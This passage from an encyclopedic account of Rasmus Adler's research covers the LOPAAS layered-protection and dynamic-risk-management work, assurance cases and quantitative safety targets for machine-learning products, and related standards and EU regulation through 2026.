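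For these reasons, Schneider and colleagues do not want safety to depend on learned components. They propose several layers of protection, with safety depending on the innermost layer, which is simple and conventional. The outer layers may contain AI and should work so well that the innermost layer hardly ever has to act. This is less strict than Adler's 2019 position that monitors should be fully understandable, but it keeps his main requirement for the innermost layer. That layer has to catch the rare cases in which all the others have failed, and it has less information than they had.

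### LOPAAS

Adler led LOPAAS (Layers of Protection Architecture for Autonomous Systems), a project on such an architecture by Fraunhofer IESE, Fraunhofer IKS and the University of York. Fraunhofer IESE's *Autonome Systeme erfordern Paradigmenwechsel im Safety Engineering* (2021) announced a budget of 3 million euros over three years from an internal Fraunhofer programme. IESE contributed dynamic risk management, IKS worked on trustworthy AI-based perception and on monitoring its uncertainty, and York contributed its experience with safety arguments. The partners wanted to develop a reference architecture and the argument for its safety, and to bring the results into standards.

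The project concerned robotaxis, driverless shuttles and motorway pilots for private cars. Its starting point was that automated cars drive slowly and hesitantly. In Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (2023), Adler blames worst-case assumptions, which engineers base partly on the physics of how objects move. A car that always assumes a pedestrian at the kerb will step into the road has to slow down for every pedestrian. He adds that it is hard to assess several risks at once, such as a pedestrian on the left and a cyclist on the right. He wants vehicles to have an understanding of risk that "does not calculate the worst case and thus does not overestimate all risks". The researchers used causal Bayesian networks to represent how the relevant factors depend on one another.

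Worst-case assumptions have an advantage over Adler's alternative because, if they cover the worst case, nobody has to know how often it occurs. A probabilistic system can be wrong about the frequencies, and even if it is right, it will sometimes accept a risk that leads to an accident. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Adler treats this as an ethical question in the abstract of a SafeTRANS talk, *Künstliche Moral im dynamischen Risikomanagement*. He considers the way a machine weighs risks against one another and against benefits part of its "artificial morality". He distinguishes these everyday trade-offs from the well-known dilemmas about whom a car should hit, and argues that engineers need methods for aligning the trade-offs with the values of individuals and society.

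The method made most progress in warehouses. In a project with Hitachi, autonomous vehicles used a worker's current task, or earlier movements at the same spot, to estimate how likely the worker was to walk into their path, and braked only when the risk required it. In 2023 Adler told Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft that the approach worked very well in such simple environments and that Hitachi planned to use it in its driverless forklifts. He did not give figures for efficiency or accidents. The team had not yet adapted the method to complex traffic, but intended to do so for robotaxis and motorway pilots by the end of the project in June 2024.

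It is unclear how much the team achieved on the road. The 2023 announcement describes a dynamic risk management system as part of a reference architecture, but gives no measurements of how much faster or more safely a car drove with it. Adler's publication list on csauthors.net, *Rasmus Adler*, extends to 2025 and has no paper with LOPAAS in its title. There are no documented results from the project for 2025 or 2026.

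Related research has continued in Kaiserslautern. In *Shifting Risk Assessment from Design Time to Runtime for Highly Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis that Liggesmeyer co-supervised, Haupt (2025) gave a motorway assistant a knowledge base and safety rules from which it could infer risk while driving, and tested it in simulated motorway scenarios. *Dynamic Risk Managment for Autonomous Vehicles in Pedestrian Zones*, an undated project description from the university's robotics laboratory, RRLab, describes a plan to combine the laboratory's models with those of Fraunhofer IESE and evaluate them in simulation and on an autonomous shuttle bus.

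## Evidence, standards and policy for machine learning products

A manufacturer who wants to sell a machine in the European Union has to show that it is safe, usually by following a standard. Since 2021, much of Adler's work has concerned products that contain machine learning, for which the standards give too little guidance. His main co-author on this subject is Michael Kläs, who also helped develop the uncertainty wrapper.

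### Why the standards fit badly

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Kläs, 2022) explains the problem using industrial machinery. ISO 12100, the field's basic standard, requires designers to take three steps in order. They first remove hazards, for example by giving a robot arm a weaker motor. They then add protective devices, such as a light barrier that stops the machine when someone reaches in. Finally, they warn users about the remaining risk. If a protective device depends on software, engineers use a functional safety standard such as IEC 61508. They rate the risk on a scale of safety integrity levels (SILs) and look up in tables which development methods each level requires.

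Autonomous machines make the first two steps harder. A weak motor slows the arm even when nobody is near it. A mobile robot that steers around people gets more done than one that stops for them, but it has to predict where they will go. In an open yard it may meet cyclists or something its designers never considered, and the evasive manoeuvre they specified could then be dangerous.

Machine learning models have no complete specification to test against. Developers train a model to recognise pedestrians, for instance, because they cannot write rules for every way a pedestrian might look. Testers can only run the model on examples and estimate its error rate statistically.

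The tables in IEC 61508 are for hand-written code. Standards committees could add tables for machine learning, but Adler and Kläs doubt that anyone could show that the new methods are as effective as the old ones, because the standards do not define how effective the old ones have to be. The numerical targets in IEC 61508 apply to random hardware faults, whereas software faults are systematic and produce the same error whenever the same situation occurs.

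Machine learning would also struggle to meet those targets. SIL 4, the strictest level, allows between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000. According to Adler and Kläs, models for common classification tasks get between one case in 10 and one in 1,000 wrong, so even the best fail ten times as often as SIL 4 allows. Some models could meet the lower levels, which allow more failures, but the tables are missing for every level.

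### Claims and evidence

Adler and Kläs propose to use assurance cases instead. The engineers choose measures that suit the product and then have to argue that these are sufficient. Hauer, Adler and Zweig, in *Assuring Fairness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2021), give the example of a claim that a system detects pedestrians reliably enough under the conditions for which it was designed. A much simplified case for such a detector might look like this:

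| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector recognises pedestrians reliably enough on city streets in dry daylight. |
| Argument | This is true if the detector misses few enough pedestrians in tests, the test images resemble those streets, and a monitor notices when conditions change. |
| Evidence | Test results, a comparison of the test images with recordings from the streets, and a trial of the monitor. |
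| Assumption | The people who labelled the test images marked every pedestrian. |

In a real case, each part of the argument becomes a claim with its own supporting argument, and this continues until the claims rest on facts that someone can check. The assumptions often matter most. Adler and Kläs describe a factory that detects workers with an infrared camera, which works only if the camera can pick up body heat through their clothes. Once the engineers have written down this assumption, the factory can restrict what people wear so that the assumption holds.

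Suppliers can write assurance cases for individual components, and the manufacturer can connect them into a case for the whole machine. If the case is machine-readable, the machine can check some of the case's assumptions while it runs, as with ConSerts.

### How safe is safe enough

The example does not define "reliably enough". In 2021 Kläs, Adler and three colleagues proposed splitting it into two claims. The first is that the developers have made the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and the second is that the probability of a dangerous failure is below a fixed target. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) summarises the proposal.

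Developers need both a safety target and a requirement to reduce risk as far as practicable. Even the best available software might miss one stop sign in 200, which would make a car dangerous however hard its developers tried. With only a target, developers could stop as soon as they reached it, even if a cheap change would halve the remaining risk.

The target can be based on different criteria. Under minimum endogenous mortality, a new technology is allowed to add very little to the risk of death that people already face. Under a positive risk balance, automated vehicles must cause fewer accidents than human drivers, which can be easier to achieve. Manufacturers using the method must state which criterion they chose, but the method does not determine which one society should use.

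The two claims also need different evidence. Careful training and analysis of the model support the ALARP claim, while tests on data the developers have not used before support the claim about the target. Adler and Kläs add that, before making either claim, the manufacturer should show that conventional software could hardly do the job and should design the rest of the machine to limit the harm when the model is wrong.

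### Combining tests with evidence from operation

Test results alone may be too weak to prove that a model meets its target, or may make it look safer than it is. Kläs and colleagues, including Adler, therefore worked out how to combine them with other evidence. In their example, a camera system has to recognise stop signs on public roads in Germany. It fails dangerously if it overlooks a sign and gives no warning that it might be wrong. The developers must show with 99.99 per cent confidence that this happens for at most 0.2 per cent of stop signs. If they test the model on 100,000 images of stop signs, it has to miss fewer than 149. This is stricter than the 200 misses that a rate of 0.2 per cent would mean, because a model that falls short of the target could still do well on one sample by chance.

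This calculation assumes that the system is only ever used on German roads as they were when the developers collected the images. But drivers cross borders, and the design of signs changes. The full formula is

*p* ≤ *f* · (1 − *s* − *d*) + *s* · (1 − *e*)

where *p* is the probability of a dangerous failure and *f* the highest failure rate consistent with the tests. The probability that the system is operating outside its intended conditions is *s*. A check during operation catches at least a share *d* of the model's failures, and the system recognises a share *e* of the cases outside its conditions. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside those conditions, so the formula assumes that the model always fails there.

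The table adds one consideration at a time.

| Added to the argument | Highest failure rate *f* that meets the target |
|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.20% |
| The system is outside its conditions 0.05% of the time | 0.15% |
| A check catches 30% of the model's failures | 0.21% |
| Satellite positioning recognises most trips abroad | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test images have wrong labels | 0.15% |

The 30 per cent figure is cautious. In the example, the check catches 85 of about 200 failures, or 42.5 per cent, but a sample that small supports a claim of only about 30 per cent at the required confidence. The two safeguards allow a noticeably weaker model, but one wrong label in a thousand cancels that gain if, as the last row assumes, every wrong label hides a dangerous failure. For some developers, checking labels may be a cheaper way to get approval than improving the model.

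The least certain number is *s*, which depends partly on expert judgement. If its true value were 0.2 per cent, driving outside the intended conditions would use up the whole allowance, unless the car recognised some of those cases. Kläs and colleagues recommend using software that detects unfamiliar images, but they leave it out of the calculation because nobody can measure how much it misses. They had not yet tried the method on a real product and planned to do so next.

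### The ExamAI workshop

Adler and Kläs presented assurance cases to practitioners at a workshop in ExamAI, a project funded by the German labour ministry on testing and auditing AI. Participants came from industry, the statutory accident insurers, commissions for occupational safety and standardisation, and German, European and international working groups on AI and safety. The discussion focused on manufacturing.

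The participants raised several practical problems. Two auditors might reach different verdicts on the same case, because existing guidance covers how to examine a case but not when to accept it. Researchers also disagree about how to structure a case. For example, AMLAS, a widely used method from the University of York, differs from the approach of Kläs and Adler. Companies worry about trade secrets, because a complete argument runs from the supplier through the manufacturer to the operator, but outsiders cannot find mistakes in parts that a company hides. Few people know both safety engineering and data science. A checklist also needs less thought than a case and can be faster and cheaper.

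The project made three recommendations to policymakers. Governments should create places where companies can try out the approach, and help to pay for them, because the first companies to do this work bear costs while others share the benefits. They should also support standardisation, in which small companies and research institutes often cannot afford to take part. Finally, safety engineers should rely less on checklists, and AI developers should work more rigorously. Beining (2021) presented the same recommendations to politicians in German in *KI in der Industrie absichern & prüfen*.

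Adler and Kläs report on a discussion of their own proposal and do not say how many participants supported it. Their account is useful for identifying the obstacles practitioners expected, but it is weak evidence that assurance cases would work in factories.

*Safety in AI systems*, an article for KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, recommends that laws set the claims at the top of an assurance case and leave the details open. A detailed requirement, such as a particular test, may not contribute to a valid argument for some products and would then only add cost.

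### Convincing but wrong

An assurance case can convince an auditor and still be wrong. The manufacturer who writes it wants approval, and a tidy argument can distract from a hazard that nobody included. Calculating a level of confidence in the argument does not solve this. Adler and Kläs cite research that concluded no technique for doing so is good enough for deciding which critical systems to put into service.

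One of Adler's replies, made with Kläs, is that a checklist also rests on an argument, namely that a product will be safe if its maker completes the list. Because the standard doesn't include this argument, nobody can easily check whether it still holds for a new kind of machine. This is a good reason to prefer an explicit argument to an implicit one, though an explicit argument can still be unsound.

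They also want manufacturers to keep testing the argument after the product is on sale. Under UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous products, engineers can attach measurements called safety performance indicators to individual claims and assumptions. For example, if a case assumes that cyclists rarely enter a yard, the machines can count how often they do. This works well for common events, but rare ones take much longer to check. By the same calculation as in the fog example, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million kilometres without a fatal accident to show that such accidents happen less than once every 100 million kilometres.

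Wolny, Vock, Adler and Holoyad presented *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* at the ESREL conference in 2025. Wolny and Vock work at Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, and Taras Holoyad works at the Federal Network Agency. The paper concedes that there is little empirical evidence for the value of safety cases. It replies that the same is true of many software engineering methods because convincing experiments are expensive, but this does not show that safety cases work.

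They propose publishing an example case for an autonomous machine and inviting anyone to challenge its argument. They were still looking for a suitable machine when they published the paper. Participants would name the types of argument, collect counterarguments and compare different versions. This would expose the argument to critics who have no stake in the product.

### Fairness

Adler has also applied assurance cases outside safety. With Marc Hauer and Katharina Zweig of the Algorithm Accountability Lab in Kaiserslautern, he asked how a company could justify the claim that software for selecting job applicants is fair. Computer scientists have proposed about 20 measures of fairness, and some conflict, so no system can satisfy them all.

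Hauer and colleagues suggest that developers, lawyers, ethicists and members of the affected groups start by collecting concrete examples of decisions that people might consider unfair. The group then chooses measures that would detect such decisions and sets a limit for each. The limits become automatic tests, and the assurance case records why the group considered them sufficient. For example, a test might change the gender on real applications and check whether the result changes.

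The choice of test data also affects the measured error rate. Suppose that 900 men and 100 women apply, and the software wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women. The average across all applicants is 6.5 per cent, which obscures the much higher rate for women. In a test with equal numbers of men and women, the average is 12.5 per cent. Hauer and colleagues therefore suggest that a company may need separate limits for realistic and balanced data.

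They accept that another group of experts could reach a different result and that their method cannot define fairness. They also use a rather narrow goal in their example, which is to make the software fair enough to minimise the risk of lawsuits. Applicants who never learn why they were turned down are unlikely to sue, so a company could meet this goal and still treat people unfairly.

*Using Assurance Cases to assure the fulfillment of non-functional requirements*, a later paper by Hauer and Zweig without Adler, presents lessons from using the approach. *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (2025), by other researchers, includes open-source software that gathers evidence for a fairness argument throughout a system's life.

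### Standards and law in 2026

In their article for KAN, Adler and Kläs list three documents the LOPAAS partners were contributing to: the German application rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61 on autonomous systems, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI and functional safety, and PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles. Adler's biographies do not name the standards committees he has joined. In his 2022 farming talk, he used a picture from DKE/AK 801.0.8, a working group on the German rule, but this does not establish that he was a member.

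Assurance cases are more established in the car industry than in machinery. According to Wolny and colleagues, they are central to ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 and the cross-industry German rule. The main machinery standards do not include them, and neither do TR 5469 and its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

TS 22440 is the most important of these for Adler's subject. The project description of its first part, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Adler's safety supervisors are based on the second of these. The German project began in February 2025. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, still listed the TS 22440 series as under development in July 2026. The European standard on AI risk management was also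 unfinished, although one on quality management under the AI Act had appeared.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027.

Wolny and colleagues found an odd connection between the two laws as they stood in 2025. A safety component with AI counted as high-risk only if an outside body had to assess it. For a system that detects people near a machine and does not keep learning after its sale, this could depend on whether there was a harmonised standard that manufacturers could follow to show compliance. A new standard could therefore remove the same detector from the high-risk category. The paper also criticises both laws for not explaining why a product that meets their requirements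 would be safe.

Adler has worked on what manufacturers should tell people about AI products in health care. In *Could transparent model cards with layered accessible information drive trust and safety*, Gilbert, Adler and colleagues (2025) discuss model cards, which are short descriptions of an AI model, and graphical labels like those on food. They argue that patients, health care providers and the organisations that introduce such products need different information, so short labels should lead to more detailed layers, fit in with regulation and be tested with users. Holoyad was again a co-author. Adler was the second of four authors, but his individual contribution is not documented.

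### Regulation as something to design

Adler's broadest policy argument comes from DynaSoS, the project on large networks of independently run systems. He and his colleagues want engineers, who usually treat the law as a fixed limit, to treat it as something they can help change. They argue that regulation sets the direction of a transformation and engineering only speeds it up, so better engineering makes matters worse if the direction is wrong.

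Adler and colleagues give an example from electricity grids, where trading rules adapt to the state of the network. Each section has a traffic-light status, and when it changes from green to amber or red, different rules apply so that trading does not endanger the network. Most regulation changes far more slowly. Adler and colleagues suggest that laws should set goals and leave the details to standards that machines can interpret, which resembles Adler's advice on assurance cases.

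The interviews and workshops support only part of this argument. Mobility experts, for example, did consider non-technical problems a bigger obstacle to shared transport than developing safe driverless shuttles. But none of the systems engineers suggested unprompted that their field was too narrow. Adler and colleagues think this is because the interviewees work in or for industry and do not face questions of governance every day. They may be right, but the call for a wider field is their own conclusion.

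Farming is Adler's main example of safety rules holding back a useful technology. In the 2022 talk he argued that autonomous machines could make farming more sustainable and improve animal welfare. He called for new safety concepts and for regulations or standards that include them. Fraunhofer IESE's *Making agriculture sustainable with AI and autonomous systems*, a white paper that lists him as the contact, makes this case in more detail. Robots can remove weeds mechanically, or treat single plants instead of spraying a whole field. Adler and colleagues add that field robots hardly compact the soil and can steer around strips of wildflowers.

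The white paper cites a 2019 study in which experts predicted that supervised autonomous machines would have more than 80 per cent of the European market by 2045. The experts named safety as a major obstacle. A farmer can put up a fence with a gate that stops every machine when someone opens it, but on many farms this would be too expensive or would harm the environment. Otherwise the machine has to detect people itself, even in a crop taller than they are. A drone could fly ahead and transmit what it detects, or the machine could use AI, which would need the kind of evidence that Adler and Kläs describe. Fraunhofer IESE does not say when such safety concepts might be in everyday use.

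Adler also returned to the question of who is responsible for an autonomous machine. In 2022 slides published by Fraunhofer IESE, he argued that it makes no sense to give people more responsibility than authority, citing the operator of a machine in autonomous mode as an example.
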